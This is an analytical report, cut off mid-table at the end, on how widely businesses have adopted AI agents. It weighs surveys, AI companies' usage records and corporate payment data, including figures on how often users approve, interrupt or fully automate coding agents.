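KPMG also reports that the share of organisations coordinating several agents across workflows doubled in a quarter, from 9% to 18%. In a sample of 204, that is a rise from about 18 respondents to about 37. The increase may be real, but the series moves so much that confirming it would take several more quarters of data.

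The research and advisory firm Gartner surveys chief information officers (CIOs) and other technology executives each year. In *CIO Planning for 2027* (Gartner, 2026), 37% of respondents had already deployed agents and another 34% planned to within twelve months, but only 13% reported significant value from AI tools so far. The previous edition (Gartner, 2025) had 2,501 respondents worldwide, more than ten times as many as KPMG's latest survey. Technology executives should also know better than most which systems their companies run, although they may not know about agents that other departments bought.

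If all the planned deployments went ahead, 71% of these organisations would have agents by the summer of 2027. Firms have a mixed record in predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared expectations in the Census survey with later results. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. They were more accurate by late 2025, when just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. McKinsey's respondents were much less accurate about jobs, as 32% had expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, but only 14% reported that it had. Installing an agent is harder than starting to use a chatbot and easier than reorganising a workforce, so the 34% with planned deployments is best read as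 a sign of intent.

### Official and central-bank surveys elsewhere

In the second quarter of 2026, Statistics Canada found that 19.2% of Canadian businesses had used AI over the previous twelve months. The American rate for the same quarter was similar, at about 21%, but the survey questions differ. Canada's covers a year instead of two weeks, which should raise the figure, and covers only the use of AI in producing goods and delivering services, which should lower it. Growth was uneven even among the leading industries, with use rising over the year from 31.7% to 40.4% in finance and insurance but only from 30.6% to 32.4% in professional, scientific and technical services. The Canadian survey groups virtual agents with chatbots in its list of AI applications.

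*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher figure, with 69% of firms actively using AI. The team, which includes economists at the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. But the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

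### Reconciling 18% and 78%

The widest gap in Allen's note is between two surveys of American firms from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI at the end of the year. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which had 1,032 responses from executives in November, found that firms using AI employed 78% of the workforce.

Surveys differ in whether they weight firms equally or by employment. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but account for 56.2% of employment. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% with firms weighted equally and 56.2% with firms weighted by employment.

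Weighting can't close the whole gap, however. The Census Bureau's own employment-weighted figure is 32%, so the change of weights accounts for about 14 of the 60 points. Even if every large firm used AI and smaller firms used it at the Census rate of 18%, the employment-weighted total would be

56.2% + (43.8% × 0.18) ≈ 64%

The rate could reach 78% only if firms with about half of the smaller group's employment also used AI. So executives at small and medium-sized firms must be reporting AI use much more often than the people who fill in the Census form. Allen's note confirms this, because the rate is still 69.4% when every firm in the executives' survey counts equally.

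Allen thinks the biggest cause of the differences is probably who is in each sample and what unit it counts. Only 2.2% of Census respondents are firms with 250 or more employees, compared with 27.4% in the executives' survey. John Haltiwanger, a co-author of the Census study, makes a similar case in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). The Census team found rates of 50% to 70% among larger firms in industries that use a lot of AI, similar to those in the executives' surveys. This concentration doesn't fully explain the economy-wide gap, because large firms already have their full weight in the 32% figure. A sample tilted towards finance and professional services could explain some of the rest.

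Much of the remainder seems to come from what counts as using AI. The estimates form a ladder:

| What the survey counts | Who answers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function, each firm counting equally | Businesses in the Census survey | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | Businesses in the Census survey | 32% |
| Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, weighted by employment | Businesses in the Census survey | 41% |
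| Firms using large language models, weighted by employment | Executives | 54% |
| Firms using any of seven kinds of AI technology, weighted by employment | Executives | 78% |

The highest figure is so high partly because the executives' list includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. A warehouse with a robot but no chatbot would count. A list of technologies is also a better reminder than a question about whether the business used "AI" in the last two weeks. The Census question gives machine learning as an example of AI, but someone answering it may not think of a forecasting program installed years ago.

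The two middle figures, 41% and 54%, are closer to measuring the sort of AI that could turn into agents. The Census figure of 41% is probably too low. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers individuals rather than firms, 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their jobs. An employment-weighted figure counts all of a firm's employees even if only one in five uses AI, so firms with at least one user should employ well over 41% of workers. Some Census respondents must be unaware of what their colleagues do or think it too minor to mention, and about one in ten answer that they don't know. The executives' figure of 54% may be too high, since Allen notes that senior leaders can feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

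### "Using", "scaling" and "autonomous"

Estimates of agent use have the same problems, and they also depend heavily on what counts as an agent. In May and June 2025, Gartner surveyed 360 managers of business software at organisations with at least 250 employees. According to Gartner (2025), 75% were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already deployed one. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight.

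The threshold for "scaling" makes a similar difference. McKinsey found that 44% of respondents' organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 respondents from January to April 2026 and found that only 22% had successfully scaled AI across multiple business units or adopted an AI-first approach. A company that has only started can say it is scaling AI, but not that it has successfully scaled it.

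An agent is a kind of AI system, so if about a quarter of American firms use AI, according to the Census figures, no more than about a quarter can be using agents. KPMG's 53% is compatible with that limit only because it covers companies with revenue of $1 billion or more.

### Speed, and whose numbers to trust

Surveys measure change better than they measure levels if the question and the sample stay the same, because a misunderstanding that inflates the answer in both years mostly cancels out in the difference. By that standard, the best survey evidence of a shift to agents is McKinsey's figure for large organisations, which rose 13 points, from 27% to 40%, in about eleven months. The best evidence about AI as a whole is the Census series, which rose about seven points from November 2025 to October 2026.

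The Census figures don't reliably show whether adoption is accelerating, because the new question is broader and the additional uses it counts may have spread on a different timetable. The rate rose by 3.9 points in the last year of the old question and by 7.3 points in less than a year of the new one. Relative to the starting rate in each period, however, growth slowed from 68% to 42%.

The surveys also can't show how much work has moved from tools to agents. A company that had one agent in its IT department one year and agents doing half of its programming the next would count as scaling agents in both years.

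Surveys by companies that sell AI or advice about it deserve less weight than official ones. The Census Bureau samples businesses of every size, publishes its exact wording and response rate, and reports margins of error. Commercial surveys usually reach a few hundred or a few thousand executives who agreed to take part, and people interested in AI are probably more willing to answer questions about it. Sellers also choose which comparison to headline, as KPMG did with its 26%. APMdigest's *Google Cloud* article reports that 52% of executives in a Google Cloud study said their organisations had deployed agents. Google sells such agents, and potential customers may feel some pressure to buy them if they read that most competitors already have them.

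McKinsey, KPMG and Gartner also earn money from companies' plans for AI, but theirs are nearly the only surveys that cover agents. It makes sense to trust them most where the results are awkward for the firms that ran them. McKinsey found no increase in the share of organisations with any profit from AI, KPMG found that deployment of agents had stopped growing for a quarter, and Gartner found that only 13% of technology executives had seen significant value from AI tools.

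## What AI companies' usage records show

AI companies' usage records come closer to measuring how much agents do than surveys, which count the firms that have them. By June 2026, OpenAI's Codex wrote most of the text that organisations received from Codex and ChatGPT combined, although most users at those organisations didn't use Codex. In Anthropic's records, experienced programmers let Claude Code run without approvals more often than beginners do. In Anthropic's ordinary chat product, people hand over whole tasks only slightly more often than they did in early 2025.

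### How the companies study their own customers

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid having staff read customers' messages. A language model reads a sample and labels each conversation, for example by the kind of task or by how much the user delegated, and researchers work with the totals. These labels are hard to check. OpenAI compared its labels for users' occupations with the job titles of a small group of its own employees. The model classed over 90% of the engineers as developers, but they are probably easier to classify than customers whose jobs combine many kinds of work.

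Each company also sees only how its own products are used. If a firm cancels ChatGPT and buys Claude Code, OpenAI's records show a lost customer and Anthropic's show a new one, but neither company can tell that the firm has moved from a chatbot to an agent. The companies can't see what people check outside their products either.

Both companies benefit if readers conclude that agents are taking over. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors. Two of the academics who co-wrote OpenAI's Codex study worked on it as paid contractors for the company. Outsiders can download summary data from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, but they can't check its labels against the conversations.

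### Codex's share of users and of text

The Codex study, by Johnston and colleagues, compares individuals on personal plans (free or paid), people in organisations on Business and Enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own staff. The figures below cover the four weeks to 11 June 2026.

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
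| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

The shares are of Codex and ChatGPT together, so they leave out any agents that firms have built for themselves through the API.

OpenAI's Codex had more than five times as many weekly users on 1 June as on 1 January. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with any activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. A project with a single agent-written change counts as much as one that agents maintain, so this share, like the number of Codex users, measures how widely agents have spread and not how much they do.

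OpenAI's engineers switched to Codex before its other staff, and customers may or may not follow the same order. By January 2026, engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, while lawyers and recruiters hardly used it. Codex produced about 20% of the tokens in those departments by early April and about 75% within another month. Johnston and colleagues observe that OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked much like its business customers in mid-2026, and they treat the company as a preview of adoption when there are few obstacles.

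OpenAI's employees face few obstacles to using agents. They have no usage limits, know the models well and attended training sessions during the months when they switched to Codex. A law firm that pays for its tokens and has confidential client files faces more obstacles. Still, the switch by OpenAI's lawyers is evidence that agents can be useful well outside programming.

The 99.8% figure also partly reflects which product people use, because the study counts everything in Codex as agentic. That includes quick questions an employee might otherwise have asked ChatGPT, which don't involve delegating any work.

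### Why token shares overstate the change

In organisations, the average Codex user receives about ten times as many tokens from Codex as the average active user receives from ChatGPT. Among individuals, the ratio is around twenty or more.

With ratios like these, a small change in what people do produces a large change in the token share. Suppose a job takes 1,000 tokens in chat and 20,000 with an agent, which has to write commands, edit files and try again when a test fails. If a firm moves one job in ten from chat to the agent, the agent's share of tokens rises from zero to 69%.

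Johnston and colleagues provide a better measure by working out Codex's share for each person and then averaging across people, so that a heavy user counts no more than a light one. The two methods give strikingly different results:

| Job in customer organisations | Codex's share of all tokens | Codex's share for the average user |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 88.3% | 26.8% |
| Legal staff | 17.6% | 1.9% |

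Most of the gap comes from people who never open Codex and so count as zero. The average engineer's Codex share had quintupled since the start of the year, which is good evidence for the prediction that agentic use will gain share. But in June 2026 the average engineer at these firms still got nearly three-quarters of their AI-written text from ChatGPT.

Even the per-person average measures the amount of text, which is a poor guide to the value of work. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report found that Claude conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. At OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. The legal employees probably did not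 do 13 times as much legal work. Token counts are a much better guide to computing costs, so they matter for prices and revenue.

### Bigger jobs, and several at once

To find out whether people were delegating bigger jobs, Johnston and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request without AI. The share of Codex users who sent at least one request worth eight hours or more of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The share who sent at least one worth an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

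This is stronger evidence of delegation than the token shares because it doesn't depend on how much text an agent writes. But the share can also rise because people use Codex more often, since someone who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one big one. If typical requests had stayed the same size, users would have needed to send roughly 14 times as many a month to raise the share from 2.1% to 25.6%. Heavier use probably explains only part of the rise.

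The time estimates are rough. The researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found a correlation of 0.65 between its estimates and the average time of the five fastest human solvers. Contest problems are short and self-contained, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model can estimate a day's work in a messy codebase. The estimates also cover the tasks people requested, whether or not Codex completed them. They come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, so they exclude business plans.

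The first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. This suggests that users hand over most of a job at once and then ask for corrections.

Running several agents together is still unusual outside OpenAI. In one week of June, 67.4% of Codex users in organisations never had two tasks running at the same time, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's staff. At some point that week, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had five or more running at once. Reusable instructions have spread faster. Codex users can save the steps of a recurring job as a "skill". The share who used at least one skill in a week, including those OpenAI supplies, rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in June. Unlike a single long session, a saved skill is a sign that someone expects to delegate the same job again.

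### Leading and typical firms

OpenAI ranks its business customers each month by output tokens per active user. Its *Enterprise signals* compares the top tenth, called "frontier firms", with a middle tenth, called "typical firms". Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many by June. The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times.

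OpenAI concludes that the leading firms are pulling away because they delegate more. This is partly circular because OpenAI ranks firms by tokens, and a firm whose engineers take up Codex rises to the top almost automatically. OpenAI also redoes the ranking every month, so the top firms in June may not be the same as in January. It cautions that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, and it doesn't compare the firms' profits or market share, so the widening gap is not evidence that firms without agents are losing ground.

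Counting users avoids some of these problems. Plugins connect an agent to company data and software. In a given week, 21% of active users at frontier firms (the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's customers) used them, compared with 9% at typical firms. For skills, the figures were 19% and 3%. Even at frontier firms, about four in five active users did not use plugins in a given week, and a similar share did not use skills.

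The same report gives the largest growth figures for work outside engineering. Since February, the number of weekly Codex users at enterprise customers had grown 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying user numbers, but the number of legal users must have started close to zero. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex wrote only 1.9% of the average legal user's tokens in June, after most of that growth.

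Some of this new use falls outside the department's ordinary work. OpenAI classified more than 10 million messages and found that coding and "system or agent operations" made up nearly 75% of those sent to agents, while writing was the most common use of ChatGPT. Recruiters devoted 32% of their messages to system and agent operations, and designers devoted nearly 60% of their agentic messages to coding. People may be using agents for technical work they used to leave to someone else, which would be a real change but a different one from agents taking over a recruiter's existing tasks.

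### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

OpenAI's figures measure how much people use agents but not how closely they watch them. The best source on how closely people watch agents is Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study, which covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026.

The median turn in Claude Code stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 in early January. It declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was because newcomers diluted the figures, as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

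Many new users would also hold the median down, so comparing users by experience is more informative. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. This fits the prediction that step-by-step approval falls with experience, and is the most direct evidence for it in these records.

The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, including weekends. These heavy users may have been more inclined to automate from the start. Some people may also take a while to find the setting that turns off the default approvals. Even at 750 sessions, more than half of sessions still involved some manual approval.

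Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic interprets the combination as people supervising differently, not necessarily less. That seems right for most of these users, though experienced people may also attempt harder jobs that need more help.

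Claude Code also stops on its own, and it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offers a choice between approaches, and in 12% it requests a password or other access. A better model might need to offer fewer choices, but requests for access depend on what the user or employer has allowed the agent to reach.

### Nearly a million tool calls

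Claude Code is mainly for programmers, so for a broader view Anthropic examined its sample of nearly a million API tool calls from thousands of customers' own agents. Software engineering still accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Claude judged that a human appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

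Humans were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds, and the people who attempt complex jobs may be experienced users who approve fewer steps anyway. A complex job isn't necessarily dangerous, so these figures don't show that checks are declining where errors would do serious harm.

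Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, but nobody knows how many separate jobs they belonged to. The share of jobs that included an irreversible call could be much higher. For example, if an agent makes 99 searches and edits before emailing a customer, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, even though every job ends with an action that can't be undone. Some calls may also have been less risky than they appeared. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest-looking ones were security tests, and it can't tell whether an agent that seemed to trade cryptocurrency was using real money.

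### Automation in the Economic Index

The longest record of delegation is in Anthropic's Economic Index. Each edition sorts conversations into *automation*, in which Claude completes a task with little input from the user, and *augmentation*, in which the user works with Claude, learns from it or gets feedback. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) added the first data on API customers. The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) added data from November 2025, and the March edition (Anthropic, 2026) extended the series to February. The March edition describes the latest changes mostly in words, so the February percentages for chat come from a set of unofficial notes, Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026).

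| When people used Claude | Automation in chat | Augmentation in chat | Automation on the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 41% | 56% | not measured |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | "decreased sharply" |

An apparent rapid shift towards delegation among Claude's chat users in 2025 later partly reversed. The share of "directive" conversations, in which a user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth, rose from 27% to 39% in the roughly eight months to August 2025, then fell to 32% by November.

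Some of this movement may come from changes in the classifier, since each edition uses a newer Claude model. When Appel and colleagues ran the August 2025 conversations through the previous model, they got an automation share of 45% instead of 49%. The drop from August to November was also four points, and Anthropic had changed the classifier again in between. Anthropic describes the effects of such changes as modest, but the changes in chat over time are also modest. The safest conclusion is that automation in chat rose slightly between early 2025 and early 2026, if it rose at all.

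Chat might also look less automated because the people who delegate most have left it. If 40 of 100 chat conversations are about coding, and 60% of those are automated compared with 40% of the rest, the overall rate is 48%. If half of the coding conversations then move to Claude Code, the rate in chat falls to 45%, although nobody delegates any less. Computer and mathematical tasks did move in this way between August 2025 and February 2026, becoming more common on the API and less common in chat. But this can't fully explain the November shift towards augmentation, because Anthropic found it across a broad range of occupations. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as creating files and remembering past conversations, encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively.

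Automation in the API data fell sharply in the same months that Claude Code came to make up a large part of the sampled traffic. This is surprising, since one would expect more agents to mean more automation. Anthropic notes that Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, which the classifier treats as separate tasks. Each call may look like one step of a collaboration, even if the user typed only a single instruction. PPC Land, a marketing news site, also interprets the fall as a change in how workflows get classified. If that's correct, the growing use of agents lowered the measured rate of automation.

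Experience also seems to have a different effect in chat. People who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a task with little back-and-forth, and more likely to refine the work with Claude. By Claude's own assessment, their conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often, or about three to four points when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks. Anthropic had previously guessed that sophisticated users would automate more, and acknowledges that this evidence goes against its guess. The result is compatible with the one from Claude Code, where people approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Long-standing users may well give an agent the jobs they want to be rid of and keep chat for work they want to think through.

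### The same model in two products

A task can be completely automated without giving the AI much autonomy. For example, someone who tells Claude to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole task, but Claude has few decisions to make. The Economic Index therefore began to rate Claude's autonomy separately, on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores when the user leaves more decisions to Claude.

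For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic used this scale to compare Claude Code with chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and 0.37 points higher on average. About a third of the difference arose because people make different things in the two settings, and the rest because people delegated more of the same kind of task in Claude Code. The clearest example is blog posts, which took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork but a median of one human prompt in Claude Code.

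Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model in explaining this lead. Claude Code did use stronger models more often, with 54% of its sessions running on Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, compared with 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. But among conversations that ran on Sonnet, a cheaper class, Claude Code was still 0.26 points ahead.

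The gap is small on a five-point scale, and people don't choose products at random. Someone who writes a blog post in a coding agent is probably a programmer who likes automating things, and would have delegated more in any product. On the other hand, counting Cowork with chat most likely understates the difference between agents and chatbots, since Cowork is itself an agent. The comparison does show that people give the same class of model quite different amounts of autonomy in different settings. Forecasts of the shift to agents based only on what models can do will leave this out.

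People also stayed more involved in better-paid work. Anthropic sorted work conversations in chat and Cowork by the typical wage for the task. In the top third, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the bottom third, but users took 1.53 times as many turns. This is some evidence against the prediction that people will check AI's work less even where errors are costly, although a high wage is only a rough sign that they are.

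### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic argues in its autonomy study that models can already handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the difference a *deployment overhang*. If the overhang is large, agents could take over much more work without further progress in AI.

The first piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily longer. The researchers reason that if autonomy depended only on ability, it should jump whenever a new model comes out. Because it rose smoothly, they conclude that users gave existing models more independence as they came to trust them. This is suggestive, but people switch to new models at different times, which would smooth out the jumps. Anthropic acknowledges that improvements to Claude Code itself would also produce steady growth.

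The study also reports that, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models would produce both changes even if there was no overhang, meaning that users were already giving earlier models as much autonomy as they could handle.

The comparison with METR's capability tests is the weakest part of Anthropic's evidence. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Anthropic's usage data lasts about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that the two figures aren't directly comparable. A model could finish a five-hour human task in 42 minutes, so the figures could differ even if there were no gap between what the model can do and how it is used.

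METR's figure is also for a 50% success rate in tests where mistakes have no consequences. Under the break-even condition, that rate can be good enough when mistakes do little harm but far too low when they do serious harm. A firm that keeps its riskiest jobs away from a model that fails half the time is therefore not underusing the model.

Success rates in real use seem to be lower than one might expect from the tests. In November 2025, just before Opus 4.5 came out, Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of chat conversations and 49% of API records, although the average API task would have taken a person only 1.7 hours. The API figure is probably too low, because each record contains only one request and one response, and a job may succeed several steps later. But Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which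 makes human oversight more valuable on those tasks.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* reports a different gap, between the tasks AI could help with and the tasks people bring to it. By one academic estimate, language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones, but Claude's actual use covers much less. Workers could close this gap entirely with chatbots, without giving agents any autonomy.

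The June comparison of products is better evidence for an overhang than anything in the original study, because users delegated more in one product than in another with the same class of model. This suggests that at least some of the unused autonomy in chat comes from the way the product works and from users' habits. The size of the overhang remains unknown, because nobody has measured how often the additional delegation would have succeeded or how serious the failures would have been.

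At Anthropic, the time people have to supervise agents now seems to limit how much they use them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. For someone with an eight-hour day, that would mean 48 hours of agent work a day. This figure isn't comparable with the 2.5 hours a day for the median OpenAI employee in June, because a few people running many agents can raise a company-wide ratio but have little effect on a median.

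Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in the company's Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. This is the slow human step in Gwern's argument, and Anthropic has strong reasons to remove it. Wilmers and colleagues report that employees have so far responded by building tools to see what their agents are doing and by spending more of their time monitoring them.

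## What businesses spend and what investors fund

Payment records cover many AI sellers, unlike an AI company's own usage records, and they show which firms think AI is worth paying for. In the best American records, about 1% of businesses account for most of the spending, and most of the money goes to engineering. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it was a year earlier, so customers clearly want what it sells, including agents. But neither payments nor investment can show how much an agent does before a person steps in. Ramp, the company with the payment records, has tried to measure this by looking at AI use on Sundays, but the test is weaker than it looks.

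### Ramp's payment data

Ramp, which provides American firms with corporate cards and software for paying bills, publishes a monthly AI Index based on payments by more than 85,000 firms (Ramp, 2026). A firm counts as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product or service. Ramp identifies these payments from the seller's name and the items on receipts and bills, so the index doesn't depend on whether a manager knows about the firm's AI use or understands a survey question.

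Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that 56.8% of the firms in Ramp's data paid for AI in October 2026, up one percentage point from September. That is more than twice the rate in the Census Bureau's survey. The size of Ramp's customers doesn't explain much of the gap. Half of the small businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in September, a higher share than the Census Bureau found even among firms with at least 250 employees.

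A more likely explanation is that Ramp attracts unusual firms. Ramp acknowledges that its customers grow faster than the average American business, are more open to new technology and are mostly larger. However, software startups make up less than 10% of its active customers. Ramp argues that its data show where business is heading because other firms will eventually learn from its customers. That may be true of some industries, but a firm that was quick to replace its expenses software probably likes new software in general, and other firms may never catch up.

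Ramp's index also misses employees who use free AI products or pay for their own accounts. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, adds that the index leaves out AI features inside other software. For example, Ramp will not count an agent that comes with a firm's customer database at no extra charge.

The adoption rate is of little use as evidence about agents, because a firm with one chatbot subscription counts as an adopter. The amounts firms spend are more informative.

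### A few firms spend most of the money

Ramp ranks the firms that pay for AI by how much they spend on it per employee. The figure for each top group is that group's median. The July figures come from PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026).

| Firms that pay for AI | Monthly spending per employee, July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,400 | $10,200 |
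| Top 10% | about $650 | $801 |
| Median firm | $11.95 | $16.32 |

A firm in the top 1% spends the equivalent of about $122,000 a year per employee on AI, as much as many salaries. According to TechInformed, Ramp's spending measure includes rented AI chips and other infrastructure, as well as chatbot subscriptions, coding agents and API tokens. A small company that trains its own models could therefore rank very high without delegating much work to agents.

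The median firm's monthly spending of $16.32 per employee is also hard to interpret, because it could be going to either tools or agents. A firm with 100 employees that spends at this rate has a monthly bill of $1,632. It might have bought most of its staff a $20 chatbot subscription, or it might have two programmers who run agents all day and 98 people who use no AI.

The top group is small, so its figure fluctuates a lot. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Kharazian reported that the group's spending fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. Fortune (2026) covered the fall in an article where Kharazian described a "crack in the AI thesis". But Kharazian had warned that late transactions could change the estimate, and they evidently did. A later edition of the index puts August at $8,568, 19% above the first estimate and higher than the $7,976 first reported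 for July. Much of the reported fall may have been due to bills that hadn't arrived yet.

The gap between heavy and typical spenders is very large but hasn't clearly widened in percentage terms. Between July (as revised) and October, spending rose by about 28% in the top 1% and 37% at the median firm. The gap in dollars still grew, because the top 1% added over $2,000 per employee while the median firm added about $4. Revisions to the data make this comparison rough, but the result is quite different from OpenAI's finding that its heaviest-using customers had tripled their lead in token use within five months.

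Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. The average business in that 1% therefore pays them about 400 times as much as the average business in the rest. These figures cover only payments by Ramp's customers, not the two companies' total sales. The top group is largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Total spending on AI therefore mainly reflects these companies and is poor evidence about a typical manufacturer or hospital.

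### Engineering, and now customer support

In November 2026 Ramp began to break down AI spending by department. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could classify. Kharazian attributes this to coding agents, so the figure is some of the best evidence that firms pay for agents and not only for chat. It is consistent with OpenAI's usage records, which show that engineers took up Codex long before lawyers and recruiters did.

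Engineering teams now spend less on AI than they did at their summer peak, even though they use it more, because token prices have fallen. The average price of a million tokens dropped by 21% in a month, so the same budget buys about 27% more tokens. Flat spending on coding agents therefore doesn't mean that programmers have stopped delegating work to them.

Customer support has grown much faster, from 0.8% of classified spending in June to 13.3% in October. If support departments are handing whole conversations to AI, that growth would be the first large shift to agents outside programming in Ramp's data and would support the prediction that agentic use will gain share.

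The series is new, and 1% of firms do most of the spending, so a handful of large companies that launched support systems over the summer could have produced most of the increase in support spending. Firms may also have started to label their spending by team, which would move money into the support category without changing what they buy. Kharazian suggests only that departments are "possibly" deploying customer-service chatbots. Ramp's payment records don't show whether a firm bought a chatbot that explains the returns policy or an agent that issues refunds.

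Businesses were already buying support agents before June 2026. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025) found that the largest AI contracts were often for customer-service agents and other products for large companies, not for models from the leading AI companies. The average AI contract in 2025 was worth $530,000. Some of the growth since June 2026 could come from firms that now build their own support systems on top of a model instead of buying finished ones.

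Kharazian doubts that customer support will drive growth for OpenAI and Anthropic as engineering did. Spending on AI for support hasn't grown as fast as spending for engineering did early in the year, and answering customers suits cheap, fast models better than the most capable ones. Because support can use cheaper models, spending understates AI's share of the work there compared with engineering.

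Firms that can now buy agents are also buying a lot of new simple tools. Ramp (2026) ranks the fastest-growing software companies among its customers and puts Anthropic first, with adoption up 142% in a year. Granola, which writes meeting notes, is second with growth of 261%, and Wispr Flow, which turns speech into polished text, is third with 368%. Granola and Wispr Flow probably started with far fewer customers than Anthropic, which makes high percentages easier to reach.

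### Do agents work on Sundays?

Agents that worked around the clock without supervision would also work at weekends. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026), Kharazian and Stevens, who directs applied science at Ramp, used this idea to test how autonomous business AI has become.

Sunday's share of businesses' token use fell from 9.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Equal use every day would put it at 14.3%. Kharazian and Stevens reasoned that a growing share of autonomous use would spread tokens more evenly over the week and raise the weekend's share. The latest figure is instead close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions, their measure of ordinary business activity. They concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours, and that the "software factories" many people in the technology industry describe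 have not appeared in Ramp's data.

How much this rules out depends on what people do with AI on Sundays. Suppose that a share *a* of token use runs evenly all week, and that Sunday's share of the remaining use is *h*. Sunday's share of all use, *S*, is then

S = 14.3% × a + (1 − a) × h

and solving for *a* gives

a = (S − h) / (14.3% − h)

The table applies this to Ramp's two figures, with hypothetical values for *h*.

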